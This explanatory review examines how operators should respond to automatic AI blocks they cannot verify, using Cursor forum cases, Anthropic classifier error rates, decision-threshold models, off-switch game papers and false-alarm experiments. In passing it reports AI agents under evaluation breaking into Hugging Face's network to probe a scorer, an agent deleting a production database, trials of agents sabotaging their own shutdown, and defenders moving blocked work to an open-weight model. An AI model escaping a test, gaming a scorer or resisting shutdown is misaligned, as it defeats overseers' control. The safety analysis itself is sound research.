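# How human operators respond to automatic AI shutdowns and restrictions they cannot verify

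## Automatic stops and why operators often cannot check them

An automatic safeguard is a device or program that halts a process, blocks an action or restricts a system when it detects signs of danger. Aircraft, chemical plants, hospital prescribing software and web browsers have had such safeguards for years. AI agents, which are language-model programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as a file system or a browser, have gained them recently. A person is usually still in charge of the system and has to decide what to do when a safeguard goes off, often before anyone can find out whether the danger was real.

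A thread on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, describes one such case. In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a developer had asked Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to find and repair files that an earlier model had saved in the wrong text encoding. The agent found more than 160 of them, labelled the repair critical and had just started it when the work was stopped. The notice gave a request number and the words "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy", but did not identify a file, passage or specific rule. The developer, who was repairing their own code, could not think of anything in the task that the policy might forbid. A member of Cursor's staff replied that the company had no details beyond the block itself, and suggested trying again or switching to another model. Two more blocks followed, one on a request to document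 the session and one on a plan to clean up after some tests. Nobody in the thread could tell whether something in the codebase did resemble an attack.

Such cases became more pressing in 2026, when agents under test reached systems outside the test. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was evaluating had acted inside the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the test involved about 1,200 agents, of which 700 took part in the break-in. Developers were meanwhile adding automatic blocks to their models, and in April the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers had to restart whole sessions after a block.

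### Orders, soft stops and hard stops

The block in the Cursor thread was an *automatic intervention*, a stop, block or restriction that a machine imposes, or orders a person to carry out, to prevent harm. The developer was the *operator*, the person responsible for the running system at that moment. In other settings, the operator may be a pilot or a clinician.

Here, to *verify* an intervention means to establish, before having to act, whether the hazard behind that particular intervention is real. AI safety researchers often use the word differently. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification. A safeguard can meet its specification and still leave its operator unable to verify a particular alarm. Verifying an intervention also differs from authenticating it, which means confirming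 who issued it. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether AI agents obey shutdown requests, gives the agent a signature check to distinguish an authorised operator's requests from injected ones. The Cursor developer could tell that the block came from Anthropic but still did not know the grounds for it.

Interventions differ in how much they leave to the person. Some are only orders. A resolution advisory from an aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) is an order to climb, descend or level off, and on most aircraft nothing happens until the pilots move the controls. A *soft stop* takes effect by itself but lets the person undo it, as when a browser puts a warning page in front of a suspect website and offers a way through. A *hard stop* is one that the operator cannot override from within the system. For example, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*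 lists activities, such as writing ransomware, that the company's models block by default, and users cannot apply to have that block lifted. Usage varies, however. Perez uses "hard stop" for revoking an agent's identity and authorisations, and "soft stop" for taking away its permissions or tools.

A pilot who does nothing after a resolution advisory has disobeyed it, but a person who does nothing at a browser warning has obeyed it. Disobedience rates from cockpits and click-through rates from browsers therefore measure different behaviour, even if the percentages are the same.

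A hard stop also applies only within its own boundary. The Cursor developer could not dismiss the block, but other models were available in the same editor. Some designers extend the boundary to include other models. According to Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, a coding agent, when a customer organisation's own policy check denies a request, the program does not resend it to the same model or a substitute.

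### Why the operator cannot check

Operators sometimes have too little time to check an automatic stop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 documented failures between people and AI agents. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A safeguard that catches that kind of action has to act before a person could understand the command. Pilots who receive a resolution advisory also have only seconds, because the other aircraft is still approaching. An operator whose agent has just halted often has more time, because a halted agent does no further damage and the pressure comes from the unfinished work. But halting is not always safe. Perez points out that an abrupt shutdown of a process plant can cause the release it is meant to prevent. Similarly, an agent halted midway through a change to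 a live system may leave that system broken. A careful answer from the safeguard's owner can also take longer than the job allows. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals whose legitimate work is blocked can apply for looser restrictions, and the company aims to respond within seven business days.

In other cases the evidence exists but the operator cannot see it. Cursor's staff explained in another thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, that the filter checks the whole conversation and the codebase, so even a harmless message can set it off. The user in that thread was building a work scheduler for an industrial assembly line. Such a user sees only the last message and the notice, but the trigger may be in a file that nobody has opened for months. Companies can be in a similar position. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce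 Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and contested the order while obeying it. The order came from a government, so it was not an automatic intervention, but Anthropic was in the same position as an operator who must comply before the dispute is settled.

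To check a stop, an operator would need to know the rule the safeguard applies as well as see the evidence. Developers have a reason to keep that rule secret, because anyone who knows where a threshold lies can stay just below it. AI agents make this worse, because the system probing the rule may be the one the safeguard watches. Perez cites an investigation of the July incident by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, which found that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. If the operator can read a criterion in full, an agent on the operator's machine may also be able to read it. But secrecy disadvantages honest users. Anthropic names the categories it blocks, but a developer cannot predict from a category how a *classifier*, a model that sorts requests or actions into allowed and blocked, will treat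 a particular file. The comparison with aviation does not hold here, because the logic of collision avoidance is not secret and pilots can study it in training.

Operators may also lack the expertise to check a stop. Perez treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest kind of stop, because the hazard is visible and recognising it takes no special knowledge. Recognising a hazard from an AI agent takes knowledge that few people have. A developer of scheduling software, for example, could read every line that a classifier had flagged and still not know whether an attacker could use it. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas agents go to ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes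 a similar change in cars, where drivers receive new automated functions through a software update with written notes and no test of whether they understood them.

Operators cannot always find out later whether a stop was necessary either, because a successful stop prevents the event that would have shown it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) describes a hypothetical plant operator who receives an automatic alert that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. If she replaces it, she does not find out whether it would have failed. So she may ignore the alert on purpose, with a spare pump ready, to learn whether the prediction was right. Her experiment is reasonable because a pump failure would do little harm, but nobody could safely test a collision warning this way. Some evidence can be recovered afterward.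 Engineers can take the old pump apart, investigators can reconstruct two flight paths, and a developer can sometimes replay a blocked command on an isolated copy of the system. But these checks happen after the decision, and the operator often does not see them. To the operator, a necessary stop and a needless one can look the same, and both delay work. Operators who judge by experience alone will therefore probably conclude that a safeguard is oversensitive, whether or not it is.

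### What operators do instead

Operators *comply* when they let the intervention stand or carry out what it orders. They can also comply late or in part, as when a pilot climbs more slowly than the system ordered or a developer lets the agent finish its current step before accepting the halt. Operators *override* an intervention when they cancel it or act against it after it has occurred, as Herrmann's operator does when she rejects the alert about the pump.

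To *circumvent* a safeguard is to prevent it in advance from intervening, for example by switching it off. An override affects one intervention, while circumvention also prevents later ones, including correct ones. Herrmann's operator comes close to this when she raises the pressure threshold for warnings. But her change is temporary, and she can first check old cases to see whether the correct warnings would still have appeared, a check that someone who simply turns a safeguard off has not made.

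Operators can also take the work to another system. Hugging Face did this when it investigated the July attack, before it knew whose agents had carried it out. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The staff knew that they were defenders, but the safeguards had no way to verify this. An attacker would have claimed the same and could also have switched to an open-weight model. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. This is close to circumvention, because it means planning to continue the work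 despite a block, though the company adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

### False alarms, misses and misplaced trust

A *false alarm*, called a false positive in work on classifiers, is an intervention when there was no hazard. In the forum thread *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, Cursor's staff used the term false positive for a block on a request they judged totally harmless. They could judge this with some confidence because they could see the prompt. It is harder for someone whose blocked request involved 160 files and a long conversation. A *miss*, or false negative, is a hazard on which the safeguard did not intervene. Making the same safeguard more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. How much an operator should believe an alarm depends on the *predictive value* of the interventions, which is the share that are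 right. This depends on both the safeguard's accuracy and how common hazards are.

Compliance is how people respond when the safeguard intervenes. *Reliance* is carrying on without checking when it does not intervene. The same person can rely too much and comply too little. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver left the driving to Autopilot while he watched a film, and the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had also ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

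*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues divide its effects into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. An operator makes the first kind of error by relying on a safeguard that has missed something, and the second by complying with a mistaken intervention. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to override a machine that is right. Operators who cannot verify the machine's output cannot easily notice either tendency in themselves, because the same doubt can lead to a justified override or a mistaken one.

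### Few direct studies

Few studies directly examine operators facing an automatic AI shutdown. Research on shutdown mostly tests the machine. *ShutdownMod* records whether an agent halts on request, and Perez describes more than 100,000 trials, across thirteen models, on whether agents would sabotage their own shutdown. In his reading, legal scholarship on human oversight has dealt with the supervisor's role and neglected the stop itself. Incident records do not fill this gap. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported AI incidents, and roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained involved no stop for anyone to respond to. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom document details such as approval requirements consistently, and they warn that their counts cover only what became public and cannot show how often a failure occurs.

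The closest evidence is about permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These are self-reports about letting an agent proceed, and developers who approve actions this way may behave quite differently when a safeguard has already halted the agent.

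Most of what researchers know about how people obey automatic stops comes from older machines. In laboratory experiments, researchers vary how often a warning is false and count how many people obey it. Flight recordings and pilot surveys cover responses to resolution advisories, and hospitals, browser makers and factories have records of people dismissing or disabling safeguards. Accident investigators have reconstructed individual cases in detail, including some from nuclear power. The evidence on AI includes usage data from coding agents and chat models, and user reports such as those on Cursor's forum. Researchers have also tested whether training and interface design can make compliance more reliable, mostly outside AI.

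## Theory of when to comply with a stop one cannot check

An operator who cannot verify a stop can still choose reasonably between complying and overriding. The choice depends on how likely the stop is to be right and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that the stop is right, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the harm that follows if the operator overrides and the hazard is real. An operator who complies loses C only if the stop was needless, so complying costs (1 − p) × C on average. An operator who overrides loses L only if the stop was right, so overriding costs p × L on average. Complying is cheaper when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

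p > C / (C + L)

If ignoring a real hazard is as bad as stopping needlessly, the operator should comply whenever the stop is more likely right than wrong. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent chance of a real hazard is enough to justify complying.

Doctors have a rule of the same form for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as Pauker and Kassirer first derived it. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the threshold above. The paper also warns against counting an outcome twice, in both the probability and the harm. An operator can make a similar mistake by using the full harm of a disaster as L when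 p is the chance that an action breaks a policy. L should then be the average harm from actions that break the policy, many of which would do no damage. The full harm of a disaster belongs in L only if p is the chance of the disaster.

Weather forecasters use a slightly different formula, because preparing for a storm costs money even when the storm comes. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, illustrate it with Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 lose $60 in total, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call out whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds C/L, which is $60/$600 or 10 per cent, even though as many as nine calls in ten could then be false. An operator may also lose working time to a stop that was right, but the two formulas give almost the same threshold when L is much larger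 than C. If L is 100 times C, C/L gives a threshold of 1 per cent and the other formula gives 0.99 per cent.

### How likely a stop is to be right

Bayes' rule gives p from three quantities. The hazard rate *h* is the share of all actions that are dangerous, the hit rate *d* is the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard stops, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless actions that it stops:

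p = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

This p is the predictive value of the safeguard's stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives error rates for a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones, though the company had only 52 of these to test. So f is 0.004 and d is 0.83. The company did not publish a hazard rate, so the two hazard rates used here are assumptions.

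Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million actions, 1,000 are dangerous, and the classifier stops 830 of them. It also stops about 4,000 of the 999,000 harmless actions. So 830 of about 4,830 stops are correct, and p is about 17 per cent. If only 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier makes 83 correct stops and still about 4,000 false ones, and p falls to about 2 per cent. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly give false warnings.

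A stop that is probably wrong can still be worth obeying. The table gives the average loss per stop from each choice, for two assumed values of L.

| Hazard rate (assumed) | p | Cost of complying | Cost of overriding if L = 100C | Cost of overriding if L = 20C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.83C | 17C | 3.4C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.98C | 2.0C | 0.41C |

When L is 100 times C, the threshold is about 1 per cent and the operator should comply at either hazard rate, even though five in six stops are false at the higher rate and 49 in 50 at the lower. When L is 20 times C, the threshold rises to about 5 per cent, and the operator should still comply at the higher rate but override at the lower.

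The small sample of dangerous cases adds little uncertainty to p in the first case. The classifier missed nine of the 52, or 17 per cent, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. Across that range, p varies only between about 15 and 19 per cent. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect, since ten times as many false alarms would reduce p from 17 to 2 per cent. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on its own employees' work. Someone whose files resemble attack code, as Hugging Face's log did, may get far more false alarms from the same classifier.

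The hazard rate matters just as much, and an operator can hardly learn it from experience. Over 10,000 actions, the classifier would make about 48 stops at the higher hazard rate and 41 at the lower one, a difference that chance could produce. Somebody has to investigate the stops to tell the two rates apart.

The hazard rate also depends on the operator. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* reports an experiment in which operators controlled an industrial process and their actions affected how often a warning was needed. Skilled operators cause fewer hazards, so a larger share of the warnings they get are false. Likewise, a developer who gives an agent precise instructions and narrow permissions will probably see a larger share of needless stops than a careless colleague using the same software. The careful developer may be right to trust a stop less, but that does not mean the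 safeguard is poor.

C depends partly on how the stop is designed. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. The Cursor developer whose repair job stopped halfway lost much more. An operator can often reduce C too, by complying at once and contesting the stop afterward, so that the job is delayed rather than lost. C is highest where stopping is dangerous. If abruptly shutting down a plant could do as much damage as the hazard, the threshold is one half, and none of the stops in the table would meet it.

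### What the operator's own look adds

Most operators will look at the blocked action before they decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers approved about 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, and that users approve 97 per cent of ordinary permission requests. To estimate how much looking helps, we can roughly assume that 86 per cent of dangerous actions and 97 per cent of harmless ones look fine to a person. This is rough because the figures come from different groups of people, and neither group was examining an action that a safeguard had just blocked. Someone who knows about the block would probably look more carefully.

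At the higher hazard rate, the stopped action would look fine to the operator in about 714 of the 830 correct stops and about 3,880 of the 4,000 false ones. About 16 per cent of the stops where the action looks fine are therefore correct, compared with 17 per cent of all stops. The operator learns almost nothing from seeing that an action looks fine, because dangerous actions look fine nearly as often as harmless ones.

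At this hazard rate, with L at 100 times C, the operator would need evidence about 21 times as likely to appear when the action is harmless as when it is dangerous to justify an override. Reading the command over and finding nothing wrong is only 1.13 times as likely when the action is harmless, so it isn't enough. A check that passed 97 per cent of harmless actions would have to catch at least 95 per cent of dangerous ones before a pass could justify an override. Replaying the command on an isolated copy of the system might meet that standard.

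A weak check does no harm if the operator gives it its proper weight, but it is worse than no check if the operator treats it as verification. Over the million actions in the first case, an operator who complies with every stop loses about 4,000C to needless stops. An operator who overrides whenever the action looks fine avoids nearly all of that loss but lets 714 dangerous actions through. With L at 100 times C, those actions cause losses of 71,400C. The second operator may feel more careful for having looked at every stop, but loses about 18 times as much.

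*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a more general result by calculating the best that a person and an alarm can do together. It measures a detector's sensitivity as the difference between its average readings with and without a hazard, in standard deviations. Two detectors that each have a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm has a sensitivity of 2 and the person 1, the pair reaches 2.06 at best, and only if the person weighs the alarm correctly. If the person trusts it too little, the pair does worse than the alarm alone. On this scale, Anthropic's classifier has a sensitivity of about 3.6 and the person's look assumed here about 0.8, so the person can improve the result very little but can make it much worse. The calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. If the same odd-looking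 but harmless commands mislead both the classifier and the person, the person adds even less.

A look helps more when it could change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which extends the doctors' rule to diagnostic tests, sets two thresholds for this reason. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. With L at 20 times C, the look assumed here could change the right decision only if p lay between about 1 and 5 per cent, as it does in the 2 per cent case. There, the operator should comply if the action looks suspicious, which raises p to about 9 per cent, and override if it looks fine, which leaves p near 2 per cent. Looking first reduces the average loss per stop from 0.41C to 0.38C, a small gain that disappears if the look takes any time.

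### Why a stricter safeguard can protect less

A soft stop prevents harm only if the safeguard catches the hazard and the operator complies. The share of harm it prevents is therefore the hit rate multiplied by the rate at which operators comply with correct stops. In an example with invented compliance rates, one safeguard catches 83 per cent of hazards and operators obey 95 per cent of its stops, so it prevents 0.83 × 0.95, or 79 per cent, of the harm. A stricter one catches 95 per cent of hazards, but it stops harmless work so often that operators obey only 60 per cent of its stops, so it prevents 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 per cent. To match the first safeguard, it would need operators to obey at least 83 per cent of its stops.

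This can happen even with patient operators. Anthropic's classifier has a quick first stage that errs toward blocking. On its own, this stage missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a stop from the first stage alone has about a 1 per cent chance of being right. If L is 20 times C, an operator who follows the decision rule would override every such stop, and the stricter safeguard would protect nobody. The same operator would comply with every stop from the complete classifier, even though it catches fewer dangerous actions.

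Roulston and Smith calculate how probable an event should be before forecasters warn of it, if people comply less as false warnings increase. In their simplest version, forecasters warn when the probability of an event exceeds a threshold *w*, and every forecast probability is equally common. The warnings then cover a share 1 − *w*² of events. If the compliance rate equals *w*, protection is *w* × (1 − *w*²), which is highest when *w* is about 58 per cent. The ordinary cost–loss rule would put the threshold close to zero if precautions cost almost nothing. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather.

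Roulston and Smith also model people who are more tolerant of false warnings. With C at 1 per cent of L, the best threshold for these people is about 30 per cent, because their compliance rises from roughly 40 per cent at a threshold of 1 per cent to nearly 80 per cent at 30. Raising the threshold from 1 to 30 per cent cuts expected costs by more than half. But these results depend on compliance curves that Roulston and Smith chose for illustration, and they say that the real relationship is poorly understood. The gain also shrinks to less than 5 per cent when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false warnings. That may be closer to the situation with AI agents, where real hazards seem to be uncommon. If a safeguard can rarely predict hazards with confidence, raising its threshold helps little, and improving its accuracy would help more.

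Designers must therefore tune the safeguard for the people who will respond to it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used similar mathematics to show that the alarm setting with the best error rates for the machine alone is not the best for the machine and its operator together. Hard stops have the same problem, because operators may still switch the safeguard off or take the work elsewhere.

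### A fixed rule or discretion

An organisation can tell its operators to comply with every stop or let them judge each case. Time pressure favours a fixed rule. A pilot with seconds to respond cannot estimate p, and even an operator with an hour may have no way to learn the hazard rate. Someone with data from many stops can do the calculation in advance and turn it into an instruction.

Coordination is another reason to comply. Collision avoidance systems on two aircraft coordinate their orders so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who follows their own judgement instead can make the other crew's correct response dangerous. Teams that share an AI agent have a milder version of this problem, because a block protects them only if nobody lifts it. If any of ten people can lift a block, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly lifting a correct one, the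 chance that at least one of them lifts it is about 65 per cent.

A fixed rule of compliance also helps when operators bear C while other people bear most of L. A developer loses an afternoon to a needless stop, but customers suffer if an agent deletes their data. Suppose that L is 100 times C and that only a tenth of it falls on the developer. The developer's threshold is then about 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so the developer has reason to ignore a stop with a 2 per cent chance of being right, even though obeying it is better for everyone together. A fixed rule removes this bias. It does not remove the opposite bias of the safeguard's owner, who is blamed for misses but loses little from needless stops, and so has a reason to make the safeguard too strict.

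The case for discretion starts with information that the operator has and the machine lacks. When commercial models refused to analyse the July attack log, Hugging Face's staff knew that they were the defenders. Whatever the average across all users, the chance that the refusal was preventing an attack was close to zero in their case, so the decision rule supported their going elsewhere. This knowledge is much stronger evidence than a look at the blocked command, but it is a reason to discount a stop only when the stop depends on who the user is or what the user intends. The developer repairing file encodings also had honest intentions, but they would not have made a destructive command safer.

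The safeguard may also be faulty, or an attacker may have forged the stop. If half of all stops were forgeries unconnected to any hazard, p in the first worked example would fall from 17 to about 9 per cent, and complying would still be right at either value of L. The risk of forgery or a fault is a stronger reason to override when the intervention is an order, because carrying out a wrong order can do harm directly. Faulty automatic interventions have killed people in aircraft. In such cases C may be as large as L, and always complying would be reckless.

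A rule can allow for this by listing its exceptions beforehand. A useful exception depends on something the operator can observe reliably, such as a failed signature check or an instrument reading that plainly contradicts the order. "Override if you are confident" is not a useful exception, because the testers who approved dangerous commands had presumably seen nothing wrong with them.

### The off-switch game with the roles reversed

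*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI safety paper, presents a formal model of deference, but in this model the machine decides whether to defer to a person. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether a planned action would help. The human knows the action's value to them, *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

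The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the average value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is an average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U. A rational human allows the action exactly when it is worth doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +1 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.9, because the human blocks the action when it is bad. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is fairly sure that the action is good.

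The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human in this example chose wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting would be worth 0.9 − 1.4*e*, and the robot should still wait if *e* was below about 36 per cent. If the robot estimated only a 1 per cent chance that the action was bad, it should wait only if the human erred less than about 5 per cent of the time. The robot's deference depends on its own uncertainty and on how well the human chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch because the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor.

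If the operator takes the robot's place and the safeguard takes the human's, complying corresponds to waiting and overriding corresponds to acting at once. The reason for deferring partly carries over. An operator who is unsure whether an action is safe can learn something from a safeguard that allows 99.6 per cent of harmless actions and only 17 per cent of dangerous ones. An operator who feels certain, even if mistakenly, does not have this reason to defer.

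But the game's assumptions fit the reversed case badly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three premises of the original game: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. An operator has other aims, such as finishing the job, and may not feel uncertain at all. A classifier is also not the ultimate source of information about hazards, because it does not determine what is hazardous in the way that the human's wishes determine what counts as a good outcome in the original game. It makes an estimate that can be wrong, and logs, tests or another expert might settle the question better.

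The timing differs too. The robot decides whether to leave the switch working before it knows whether the human will press it, much as an operator decides whether to leave a safeguard on. With the higher hazard rate and L at 100 times C, a million actions without the safeguard would lead to losses of 100,000C. With the safeguard and full compliance, losses would be about 21,000C, with 17,000C from misses and 4,000C from needless stops. An operator who accepted that trade-off in advance may still want to override a stop that is blocking a deadline. The odds have not changed unless the operator has learned something new, which is a reason to settle the rule before a stop occurs.

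The original game also assumes that the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets each player see things the other cannot. The paper proves that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can safely make every decision. If each has private information, always deferring may be a mistake. In the paper's example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Code for 2.0 crashes a 1.0 system, a loss of 5, while code for 1.0 simply fails on a 2.0 system, a loss of 1. If the assistant always asks first, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs 1.0 code without asking and asks only about 2.0 code,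 where a mistake does more damage, the average rises to 1.75.

Operators and safeguards usually each have private information of this kind. A classifier may have processed a whole codebase that the operator has never read, while the operator knows who authorised the work and why. Neither should therefore have the final say on everything. The file-deletion example suggests dividing the decisions by type in advance, so that an operator may override stops that depend on the purpose of the work but must comply with those that depend on what a command would do. Garber and colleagues add that better information never lowers the best joint result but can make deference less frequent. A safeguard that explains its stops might therefore lead to more overrides and still produce better outcomes. However, their model assumes that the players are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

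Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study what happens when the player deciding whether to obey misunderstands the situation. Their robot receives a series of orders from a human who sometimes errs. If its model of the human's preferences is correct, a robot that acts on what it infers the human wants does at least as well as one that obeys blindly. If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than the blindly obedient one. If the model includes irrelevant considerations, the robot obeys more often and still outperforms the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models are imperfect.

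Like the robot with the incomplete model, operators of AI agents often do not know all the possible reasons for a stop. A developer who has never heard of a particular kind of attack will not consider it as a possible reason, and will be most confident in overriding the stop exactly when that attack is the reason for it.

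## Laboratory experiments on warnings, false alarms and machines that give orders

The decision rule gives the best response to a stop that may be wrong, but people may not follow it. Psychologists have studied how people respond by giving volunteers a task and an alarm that is sometimes false. Most of these alarms only advise, so a volunteer who is too busy to respond counts as ignoring the alarm, whereas an operator who does nothing about a blocked AI agent counts as complying. Compliance rates from these experiments therefore do not transfer directly to operators of AI agents, though people's reasons for complying or not may.

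### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond to an alarm more slowly, or not at all, after repeated false alarms. Breznitz examined it in his 1984 book, *Cry-wolf: the psychology of false alarms*, and later experimenters measured how many false alarms it takes to produce the effect.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the share of warnings that were true and timed people's responses. According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, people responded quickly when 39 per cent or more of the warnings were true, so they were still quick when 61 per cent were false. They responded slowly when only 25 per cent were true, the lowest share tested.

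Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, counted how often people responded to alarms. Their 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding coordination task while alarms went off. Either 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true, and they varied in urgency, with green, yellow or red lights and matching sounds from civilian cockpits. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10 per cent tended to respond to every alarm or to none.

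Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75 times. Someone who matches that rate answers 75 alarms and ignores 25, in effect at random. About 56 of the answered alarms will be true and about 6 of the ignored ones false, so this person is right only about 62 times.

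The loss is much larger when a missed hazard is worse than a needless stop. If *p* is the share of alarms that are true, the average cost of matching is:

p × (cost of complying) + (1 − p) × (cost of overriding)

Matching means complying with the same share of alarms as are true. Its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from always complying and always overriding, so it can never beat the better of the two. Suppose 25 per cent of alarms are true and ignoring a real hazard causes 100 times the loss of a needless stop, or 100C. Over 100 alarms, the expected loss is 75C from always complying, 2,500C from always overriding and about 1,894C from matching, which is about 25 times the loss from always complying. A developer who retries a third of blocked actions because about a third of past blocks seemed wrong is making this mistake.

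Probability matching also occurs in other settings. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes a general tendency to spread choices across uncertain options even when this reduces the total reward, and cites research that treats it as an instinctive response. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may have another motive with alarms. They are reluctant to ignore alarms altogether but also want to get on with their other work, so they compromise by answering some of them.

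### When people cannot check the alarm

In four experiments with 256 students, Manzey and colleagues tested how these habits depend on an alarm's reliability. The students played control-room operators at a chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an automatic monitor classified about six containers of finished product a minute as sound (green light) or faulty (red light). The student could send each container for reworking or let it pass.

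The monitor caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of sound ones. The experimenters kept these rates fixed and varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5 to 81 per cent, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true. Each student worked at only one of these levels. The students first practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the monitor's exact error rates. A right decision earned two points and either kind of mistake lost two, and the points determined a cash bonus.

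In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, they answered about 16 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true, and almost all of them when 70 or 90 per cent were true. Individual students behaved very differently, even though the averages at the lower percentages of true alarms look like matching, which means answering alarms about as often as they are true. The table counts students by what they did in the second block. The totals come from the paper, and the split between the first three rows follows from its statistical tests.

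| Share of alarms that were true | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Answered some and ignored others | Answered at least 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 students | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% and 90% together | 0 | 5 | 16 |

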